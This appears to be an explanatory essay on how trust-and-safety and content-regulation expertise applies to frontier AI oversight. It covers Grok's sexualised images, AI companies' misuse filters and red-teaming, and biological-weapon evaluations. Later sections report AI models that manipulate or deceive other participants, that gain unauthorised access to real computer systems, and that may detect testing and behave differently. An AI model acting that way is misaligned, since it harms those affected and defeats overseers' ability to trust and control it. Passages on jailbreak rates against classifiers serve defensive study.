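Others have questioned the trial's independence. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed. The reviewer was Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, whose published statement endorses the evaluation proposal, not the results. The testers also published their report on each vendor only after the vendor had agreed with how it presented the findings. They say this was to ensure accuracy, and they put the reports and data tables on a public research site for others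 to check. Publishing the data is a good answer to worries about peer review, but letting vendors withhold agreement is harder to justify in a test that regulators may rely on.

### Testing a frontier model instead

Many of the practices for testing age checks also apply to evaluating frontier models. In both fields, testers should decide what counts as a failure before they see the results, keep the test material away from developers, use a large enough sample, and break the errors down by group. Someone who has compared false positive rates across skin tones could use the same statistics to compare how often a model's safeguards fail in different languages.

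Accredited laboratories could also help test frontier models. The Age Check Certification Scheme works under an international standard that requires certifiers to be competent and impartial. But accreditation is most informative when experts agree on the test, and the AI Security Institute thought its own methods were too new to certify a system as safe.

Content regulators have also left much of this testing to others. Ofcom and Britain's privacy regulator commissioned *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* (2023) from the Age Check Certification Scheme, the company that later ran the Australian trial, and NIST is a measurement institute, not a content regulator. An official who has worked with such testers may know how to specify a study and find flaws in its results. That is valuable in frontier oversight, but the official may still not be able to run an evaluation.

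Age estimation is also unusually easy to test, because examiners who disagree about an estimate can check the person's date of birth. There is no such record of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, so evaluators rely on substitute tasks.

The task is also fixed, since an age check takes a face and returns an age, or a yes or no. A frontier model can attempt a very wide range of tasks, and its score on any one of them depends partly on how well the testers draw out its abilities. An age-check vendor wants a high score, so it has reason to get the best out of its product, but the developer of a frontier model may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

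Finally, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, even if the examiner has the same version that the public uses. Age estimation software doesn't change its behaviour when NIST tests it. A dishonest vendor could submit a better version than the one it sells, but an examiner can catch this by testing the product on the market.

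## Regulators investigate Grok's sexual images

Around the turn of 2026, content regulators had to investigate Grok, a chatbot that was making sexual images of real people on X, a platform they already supervised. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok, and X, his social network, had built it into its service. Unlike an age-check model, which does one task, Grok is a general-purpose model.

Users could give Grok a photograph and a short instruction and get back a realistic picture of the same person undressed. The targets included children. Grok had its own account on X, so the same service could make an image and spread it. Reports of the problem emerged in late 2025, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

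Estimates of the scale are rough. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, of 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 onwards. According to the article, 53% of the images Grok had generated showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to classify the images. These figures don't measure how many images were illegal, because minimal attire is not a legal category, an 18-year-old is an adult, and software often misjudges a teenager's age by two years or more.

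Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, projected that number from a sample. It was counting sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may fall short of the legal definition of abuse material.

### The cases against X

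Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom fairly describes itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act on the reports, although Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok the weekend before the investigation opened, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*.

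Ofcom is investigating X's systems. It does not tell platforms which posts to take down, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* explains. It wanted to find out whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, tried to prevent it and removed it quickly. This included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after opening the case, and has sent more since.

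Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other, search services and pornography services. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the risk when a user posts an image made by Grok there. But it concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act's duties on illegal content generally don't apply when a user deals only with the chatbot. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI needed age checks for pornographic material, and it continued to question the company.

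The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, and whether they built in appropriate safeguards against harmful altered images.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended a 2023 investigation into the systems that recommend posts to X's users. The legal basis for the Grok inquiry is Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates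 Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission wants to know whether X submitted a specific risk assessment for Grok before its rollout, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. It had already told X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

In Australia, eSafety began with individual complaints. In January it said it was assessing those about images of adults under its image-based abuse scheme. Other complaints concerned possible child exploitation material, but the images did not meet the legal threshold, so eSafety issued no removal notices for them. It also wrote to X to ask what safeguards would prevent Grok's misuse.

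### What changed, and where the cases stand

X first began charging for part of the image service. Helen Hayes, who chairs the House of Commons Education Committee, objected that X should have stopped the service immediately, according to FE News' *MPs ‘deeply alarmed’ by Grok AI images, says Education Committee Chair*. Charging for a feature reduces the number of people who can misuse it and makes them easier to trace, but it does not change the model. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that by 16 January X had said Grok would stop "undressing" images of real people in places where this was illegal.

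Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

During its investigation, Ofcom also found that accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, open pornographic posts behind X's age gates. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. In October, Ofcom stopped pursuing the children's safety part of the investigation, without making any findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content.

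As of that October update, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think it did, it must send X a provisional notice and consider the reply before making a final decision. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026.

The European case was also undecided in early December, and Vergnolle sees it as a test of whether the Digital Services Act works at all. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

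Lawmakers have gone further than the regulators. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect in the first week of December 2026. In Britain, Keir Starmer announced in February, as prime minister, that he would bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, City AM reported.

### Judging the images

In each of these cases, someone had to decide whether particular images were unlawful, which is routine but difficult work for a content regulator. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, at first told the BBC that it had seen no Grok images that crossed the British legal threshold, according to Computing's *Ofcom contacts X over reports Grok AI generates sexualised images of children*. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the charity had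 reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11, according to Hansard's *Social Media* (2026). Both statements can be true, because analysts may decide that one sexualised picture of a child falls short of the offence and then find a worse one a few days later.

AI changes the judgement in some respects, such as when the child in an image is invented and so has no date of birth, unlike a real girl in an edited photograph. British law deals with this by treating a realistic computer-made image as an image of a child if that is the predominant impression it gives. For images of adults, the difficulty is usually establishing consent, which an analyst can't see in the picture. An experienced investigator of image-based abuse could learn these points in a short briefing, but a machine-learning engineer would need much longer to learn the law and apply it consistently.

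### Judging the paperwork

Content regulators are also trained for the next task, which is to read X's risk assessments. Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to the platform, which would do little to protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

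Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could find, without running the model, that X broke its duty to assess risks. A lawyer could make this argument with some help from a product manager, since it requires knowledge of company structure and how the products fit together.

Vergnolle cites press reports on internal documents that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. Anyone who has run a trust-and-safety team would suspect that so few people could not properly review new features or respond to abuse. But the headcount does not show which safeguard failed, and a larger team might have released the same product.

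### Judging the safeguards

Investigators have to examine both the model and the software around it to decide whether Grok's safeguards were adequate. The developer of an image editor can remove sexual material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen the user's words and uploaded photograph, and run a classifier on the finished picture before anyone sees it. The platform can also limit who uses the tool and moderate what they post. A harmful image on X shows that every safeguard in use failed to stop it, but investigators can't tell from the image alone which safeguards existed or how well each one worked.

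Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) describes tests that its researchers ran on X, and on Grok within X, in February and March 2026. They used accounts and devices that Ofcom managed and recorded what they observed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, calls this a "behavioural audit". These tests resemble the simplest kind of model evaluation. Content regulators already do similar work when they set up fictional accounts to see what a platform shows to a 13-year-old.

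This method can show that a safeguard fails, as the Reuters reporters did using only the product. Measuring how often it fails is harder, because the result depends on which requests the testers choose and how many times they try. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to undress someone in a photograph, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the filter works, but a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image. With a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance is still almost 10%. Real users also learn from each refusal and change their wording, so their chances may be higher.

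X's promise to block undressing only where it is illegal complicates testing. The system has to recognise a request to undress someone, decide whether the photograph shows a real person, and work out which country's law applies. Testers would need accounts in several countries, photographs of consenting adults, and invented faces for comparison. They would also need to check whether users could get around the block by disguising their location or using another version of Grok.

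Ofcom's researchers tested Grok in February and March, after X said it had changed the product. Their results can show how the later version behaved, but not what the safeguards were like in December, when the images began to spread. For that, Ofcom needs X's records, such as logs of requests and refusals, the settings of each filter, the results of tests before release, and the dates of every change. Ofcom has the legal power to demand these records, but someone has to know to ask for the history of hidden instructions and classifier thresholds, because a change to either can alter the product overnight without a new model.

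Training data is the hardest part to judge from outside. Vergnolle mentions accusations that Grok's developer trained it on child abuse material. An abusive image from Grok would not prove this, because a model that has learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful pictures of naked adults may be able to combine the two. An investigator would have to examine the dataset, for instance by checking it against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A match would be strong evidence, but without one the data could still contain abuse images that nobody had catalogued.

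### What the published decisions rest on

So far, regulators have published decisions about which cases to open and how far to take them, but none on whether X broke the law over Grok. Ofcom left out the standalone service because of how it read the statute. It narrowed the case after evidence about age gates, a familiar subject. None of these decisions includes a published judgement on Grok's filters, image-editing limits or training data. Ofcom has not published the results of its behavioural audit, so it may have technical evidence that will appear in a later decision.

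The public record names no outside technical experts in either case. Ofcom's notice attributes the work on Grok to Ofcom's own researchers, though it mentions outside agencies for other studies, including one on children's accounts in app stores. Ofcom does employ technical staff. The Commission has support from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, whose main experience is also with content and platforms.

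Asked about Ofcom's work in October, its chair, Ian Cheshire, brought up Grok's nudification and said that until the investigation "we did not know; it just appeared", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). "Nudify" apps already existed, so image editing would have been an obvious feature for a frontier evaluator to test before release.

Ofcom is now doing more testing of its own. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes a study of chatbots including ChatGPT and Grok, in which researchers pose as teenagers and adults, follow a set protocol and record how the models respond. Ofcom expects to finish the study by the end of 2026 and publish the findings soon afterwards. Researchers with a background in platform safety can do much of this work after some training in how to design prompts and repeat tests. The study should show what ordinary users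 are likely to encounter. Finding out what a determined abuser could get from the same models would take more elicitation, and probably access that the public doesn't have.

### Testing for child abuse images

Even a skilled evaluator cannot ask an image model for child abuse material to see whether it will comply. In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. Evaluators in other dangerous fields can test with a harmless substitute, but here, if the model complies, the test itself produces an illegal image.

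The British government proposed a solution in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected organisations to test models for this ability without committing an offence. The government named AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as the intended testers. It also wanted the arrangement to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to work out how to keep the material secure and protect the testers' wellbeing.

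Researchers and members of the public without authorisation would have no right to run these tests. The proposal also permitted testing but did not require it. The children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory for developers, because the companies with the weakest safeguards are the least likely to volunteer. The argument for starting with permission is that it removes the threat of prosecution for developers who want to run these tests, which helps even if others are not required to run them.

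Without authorisation, a developer can still run some lawful tests. It can check whether the model produces nude images of adults from photographs of people who have agreed to take part, and whether it refuses a written request before generating anything. It can also search its training data for fingerprints of known abuse images. These tests are useful, but only a direct test can show whether a model that refuses plain requests will comply with disguised ones, or whether a model that can draw both children and naked adults can combine them.

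A direct test needs child-protection specialists, partly because they can tell which images are illegal. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assess images against British law every day and sort the illegal ones into the severity categories that courts use. An engineer might pass an illegal image or count a legal one as a failure, and the failure rate would then be wrong however carefully the engineer calculated it.

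They also know how offenders behave. People who seek out this material use coded language, share techniques with each other and often want images of particular victims. A machine-learning team that has never studied offenders would probably test blunt requests, which a filter is most likely to catch, and so overestimate the safeguards. Specialists may also recognise a known victim in a generated image. This matters for the investigation, because it suggests someone trained or adapted the model on photographs of real abuse, and for the victim, who may now be an adult still trying to get the original images removed.

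Handling the material also takes skill. An organisation that does it needs isolated computers, strict limits on who sees what, a procedure for deleting images and reporting crimes, and psychological support for its staff. Child-protection organisations and the police have had years to develop these practices, which most AI laboratories have not needed.

The specialists can't do the whole test, however. Somebody has to check that the tested version is the one the public will use, run enough attempts to estimate a failure rate, and turn off individual safeguards to see which ones prevent failures. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, testers must also find out how easily a user could remove the safeguards by training the model further. An expert in child abuse images has no particular advantage at these tasks.

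Child-protection specialists and engineers can divide the work so that few people see any images. The specialists can choose the requests and judge the outputs on secure machines, while the engineers run the model and receive only the grades. A developer can also send its image classifier to an organisation that lawfully holds abuse material and learn what share of those images it detects, without possessing any of them. Either way, the result applies only to the version tested. X changed Grok's image tool more than once in January 2026, and each change would have required another test.

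## Trust-and-safety methods inside AI companies

AI companies already use trust-and-safety methods against people who might use a model to build weapons or break into computers. They write a policy, train a filter to detect breaches, review difficult cases by hand, investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of what they find. A moderator from a social network would recognise each step, but several also require a weapons scientist or a security specialist.

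*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the Safeguards team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

### Writing the rules

The team maintains a Usage Policy on what people may do with Claude. It decides what to prohibit by considering how likely a misuse is, how large the harm could be, and whether the harm is physical, psychological, economic, societal or a loss of personal autonomy. Outside specialists then test the policy by giving Claude difficult prompts to find gaps. Anthropic names specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, all familiar subjects for a platform. A platform's election team could also have done the work for the 2024 US election. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism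 and disinformation, helped find out when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic then added a banner that sent voters to a reliable source.

A ban on helping to make chemical weapons is easy to write, but deciding which chemistry questions it covers requires outside specialists. Anthropic works with governments and private companies on weapons risks. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how.

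### Turning the rules into a filter

A platform typically trains a filter on posts that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not. For weapons, Anthropic starts with written rules instead. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a "constitution" of what Claude may and may not help with. College chemistry homework is allowed, for instance, but making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents is not. The company generates artificial examples from these rules and trains the filter on them. It therefore doesn't need to collect thousands of real weapons conversations, but a mistake in the rules will reappear in the examples.

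Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, to build a separate filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. These are hard to identify because a legitimate nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb maker may ask similar questions, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build the filter and tried it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the filter's verdicts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

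On 300 prompts, that is about a dozen mistakes, but the figure does not separate missed weapons queries from false alarms. Writing a policy, labelling examples and checking disagreements is standard procedure in content moderation, but the labels here depended on knowledge that no moderator has, much of it secret.

Making the filter accurate and efficient enough to run on every conversation is an engineering problem. The first version of the constitutional filter cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer version, a detector that needs very little compute monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a stronger filter, which checks the question and answer together. Platforms escalate difficult posts in much the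 same way. The newer version adds about 1% to compute use and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. Dangerous queries are so rare that most refusals could still be mistakes, which is the same base-rate problem that affects the detection of harmful posts.

Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that no single attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that no one attack works on every question, but an attacker may need an answer to only one.

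Anthropic's recruitment fits this division of labour. In a post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the head of the Safeguards team seeks people with a strong machine-learning background and says they need no specific safety experience. According to the post, filtering is a hard modelling task because the line between useful and risky content is thin, especially in cybersecurity, where legitimate and malicious work can look alike.

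### Reviewing difficult cases

Anthropic uses language models to grade Claude's answers in safety tests, and people check the grades. Models grade some subjects more reliably than others. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes red-teaming at Microsoft, where staff attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. It reports that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual material, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, which only subject experts can assess accurately. In several operations, the team called in experts because neither the staff nor a model could tell how risky an answer was.

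Some of the other lessons suggest that a moderation background is useful. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a tester who knows how people misbehave online can contribute without knowing how to train a model. Judging whether content is harmful is also more subjective than identifying a security flaw, so testers need a detailed policy to judge answers against. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that safety researchers give too little attention to people who encounter harmful answers by accident. Their team has posed as users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm to see how a chatbot responds. Some testers have to read disturbing material, a problem familiar to moderators and their employers, and the team gives them support.

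The Microsoft team distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but cover only harms that somebody has already defined. When a new model seemed unusually persuasive, the team connected it to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by telephone. An investigator who has dealt with scammers could help design such a test, and an engineer would have to build it.

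Reviewers also decide which users to exempt from a filter. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it exempts some users from its weapons filters after staff check that their organisation is legitimate, follows company policy and protects its information. Staff who vet sellers or advertisers for a platform do similar checks, but they would need a scientist to tell them whether a laboratory's project requires the unfiltered model.

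### Investigating accounts

Some abuse is invisible in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, but in two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were meeting humans and paid to continue.

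Investigators study accounts over time. Anthropic's software summarises individual conversations and then analyses the summaries for signs of coordinated abuse. Staff compare an account's activity with normal use and look for related evidence elsewhere, including on hacker forums. OpenAI takes a similar approach. It says in its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

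Platforms developed these methods to find networks of fake accounts, and some of the people who used them have moved to AI companies. Ben Nimmo led threat intelligence at Meta before becoming a principal investigator at OpenAI, according to the speaker biography for OpenAI's recorded event *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025).

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about wages, hiring and dismissals at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. OpenAI's investigators concluded from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Its local staff appear not to have known who they were working for.

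The investigators checked the operators' claims against outside events because people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament called for an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. In other cases, the operators had taken credit for events they did not cause, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

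The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm. It also did not attribute the Russian campaign to a particular agency, although the evidence suggested links with a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The evidence for the Russian score includes fact-checks and official denials. The Bolivian government, for example, denied a fake recording's claim that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. A denial shows that officials noticed a story, which is easier to establish than how many people believed it.

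This investigation required Russian and Persian, knowledge of Latin American politics, and familiarity with earlier Russian operations. None of the published reasoning depends on machine learning. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI noted how closely both campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Iranians did gain something new, since a few years ago they would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Still, an experienced platform investigator could have run most of this case after learning what ChatGPT's records contain.

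### Investigating biologists

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes the same method applied to biology. Its investigators found scientists at state-linked institutions using Claude for research that could lead to medicines or to weapons. They identified who was behind the accounts from sign-up details, shared connections, grant applications and progress reports, much as a fraud investigator would. In two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its ban on users in their region, which an investigator can prove without determining what the research was for.

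Anthropic could not establish the scientists' intentions. One researcher planned experiments that could make a virus more harmful, though such experiments can also help in developing vaccines. Anthropic was worried partly because the work was meant for a military institute, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. An investigator could spot the military connection, but would need some knowledge of biology to see why the experiments mattered. Two outside biosecurity experts reviewed the report before publication.

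Anthropic also had to estimate how much Claude had helped. For one virus project, it judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because the researcher had been using weaker models. This judgment is a plausible expert opinion rather than a measurement from an uplift study. A public threat report can give outsiders evidence of attempts they would not otherwise see, but it doesn't show how many attempts the company missed.

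### The case for transfer

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on trust and safety at TikTok and later at the games company Rockstar, thinks AI companies risk relearning what platforms already know. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, offers five lessons:

1. Safety is both a social and a technical problem, so subject experts should work inside product teams and share in decisions.
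2. Companies should build safety in from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well.
3. They should publish test results and failures before somebody leaks them.
4. They should expect unintended harms and prepare to detect and respond to them.
5. People whom a product might harm should help to design it, and companies should pay them for their expertise.

Vykhrest notes that platforms took years to set up a formal system for sharing information about terrorist material, and wants AI companies to learn faster. Anthropic already follows some of this advice by publishing threat reports and passing findings to competitors. Vykhrest concedes that frontier models raise new technical problems, such as understanding their inner workings and controlling autonomous systems. Her five lessons are mostly about organising safety work, and a company could adopt them all without learning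 how to recognise a dangerous biology question. She acknowledges this in the first lesson, where she asks for subject experts.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel, members of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, argue that AI companies have too few written rules. They contrast Meta's roughly 80 pages of community standards with its AI use policy, which is just over three pages long. OpenAI's guidelines ran to little more than 1,000 words. These lengths exclude the rules that companies use to train models and filters, such as Anthropic's constitution for weapons. But a short public policy still leaves users unsure what terms such as "disinformation" cover, and platform lawyers have years of practice in defining such terms.

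In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team describes the work as going through fifteen years of moderation disputes at high speed. The essay acknowledges that platforms learned to find abuse by how it spread, such as how fast accounts reshared a post, and that private chatbot conversations lack this signal. There is also no post to leave up or take down, so the company has to decide what a good answer would be. The author thinks most of the effort should go into training the model to give good answers, with filters as a last resort. Moderation experience can help define a good answer, but changing the model takes machine-learning skill.

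Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), most of them based at Google, held six-hour workshops with 43 trust-and-safety experts from Asia, Europe and North America. Their paper, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, reports that the participants expected attackers to gain first and defenders to catch up later by using AI for detection and investigations. The researchers chose participants for their knowledge of a harm, not of AI, and began each workshop with a lesson on the technology. This supports the idea that specialists can apply their knowledge of a familiar harm to AI after a short introduction. The workshops covered child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism, but not weapons or hacking. Even among these five subjects, the researchers found that defences had to differ.

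### The price of a missed query

An insult that a moderator misses may hurt one person, who can complain, but nobody complains when a filter misses a useful answer about a weapon, even though many people could eventually die as a result.

The severity of the possible harm affects when an AI model should refuse a request. Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest user does one unit of harm and wrongly helping a malicious one does ten. To minimize expected harm, a company should refuse when the chance of malice exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If wrongly helping is a million times as harmful as wrongly refusing, the threshold falls to about one in a million, which would block a great deal of ordinary biology. A moderator can apply either threshold, but estimating how much damage a particular answer could do requires someone who understands weapons.

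Trust-and-safety staff can reply that they already handle rare and terrible cases, such as credible death threats. They know how to set a sensitive first screen and send what it catches to a better-informed reviewer, as Anthropic's filter does, and how to verify who is asking. Anthropic now thinks that a filter cannot permit the beneficial uses of highly technical research while preventing the harmful ones, and that the safest approach is to offer advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. That would make checking identities and exposing fake accounts more important, so the staff's experience with verifying users is their most persuasive reply for biology.

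### Dangerous or merely wrong

A reviewer without scientific training may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. Such a reviewer might flag a long, confident set of instructions that is useless and pass a short correction that could make an expert's plan work.

A filter can block a forbidden topic whether or not the instructions would work, and a reviewer can compare a conversation with a specialist's list of warning signs, as in the nuclear project. This is a reasonable way to enforce a known rule, though it causes some unnecessary refusals. It works less well on new science. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms, and the biology filter let most of the work through because the company had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. A list of warning signs also cannot show how dangerous a model is, since a wrong answer and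 a correct one can match the same items.

### Harm that nobody requested

A misuse programme is designed to find people with bad intentions, but a model working as an agent may do something harmful that its user never asked for. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed this risk as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). When testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, it manipulated or deceived other participants more readily than earlier models did. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which a filter for weapons questions is not designed to catch.

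Some people in AI safety consider misuse work secondary. One commenter on the Safeguards recruitment post argued that it reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Safeguards on Claude also don't prevent misuse of other companies' models, or of models that anyone can download. The head of the Safeguards team agreed that alignment was very important but said that good safeguards at one company influence other companies. Another commenter thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might also help against misalignment.

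There is some support for that view. Anthropic has a research team that develops monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, and the daily work overlaps. An investigator who can spot from an account's records that it has started running a scam can learn to spot that an agent has opened files it had no reason to touch. But those records exist only once the model is in use. Finding out beforehand what it might do unprompted requires designing situations likely to elicit misbehaviour and judging whether the model has detected that it is being tested, and experience of investigating human users gives little preparation for that work.

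## Measuring whether a model helps with biological weapons

By the time an investigator finds a suspicious biologist among a company's users, the model has already given whatever help it could. Evaluators therefore try to measure that help before the company releases the model. They first describe who might build a weapon and what would stop them, then compare the model's knowledge with that of specialists. The slowest and most expensive tests are uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

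### Who might try, and where they would get stuck

A threat model for biological weapons sets out who the attacker is, what skills and money they have, and which step they couldn't complete without help. Anthropic uses two levels, "CB-1" for help with known chemical and biological weapons and "CB-2" for help with new ones. It judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

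Evaluators need to know which step is most likely to stop an attacker, because they could otherwise spend months measuring help that barely changes the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing the first, 50% the second and 2% the third. The novice then has a 0.9% chance of completing all three. A model that raises the first step to 100% raises the overall chance to only 1%. A model that adds the same ten percentage points to the third step raises it to 5.4%, six times the original figure.

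The AI Security Institute notes that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. It also wants tests to match the attacker of concern. A virologist would ask better questions than a novice, so evaluators testing the risk from novices can take their prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems.

### Testing models against specialists

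The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true one and no false ones. Someone who guessed on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time. To set a baseline, experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

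SecureBio, a research organisation that tests models for biological risks, helped to create the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. OpenAI had switched off the model's biological filters for this test, and SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge rather than how much of it the public can access.

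Models also do well when they have to carry out a task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work that combines biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote a procedure for assembling DNA and ran it successfully on a robot.

Companies used to treat low scores on biology question sets as evidence that a model was safe. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, this no longer works because models now outperform experts on most of these sets. But a high score doesn't prove that a model would help an attacker, because specialists write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

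### An eight-week laboratory trial

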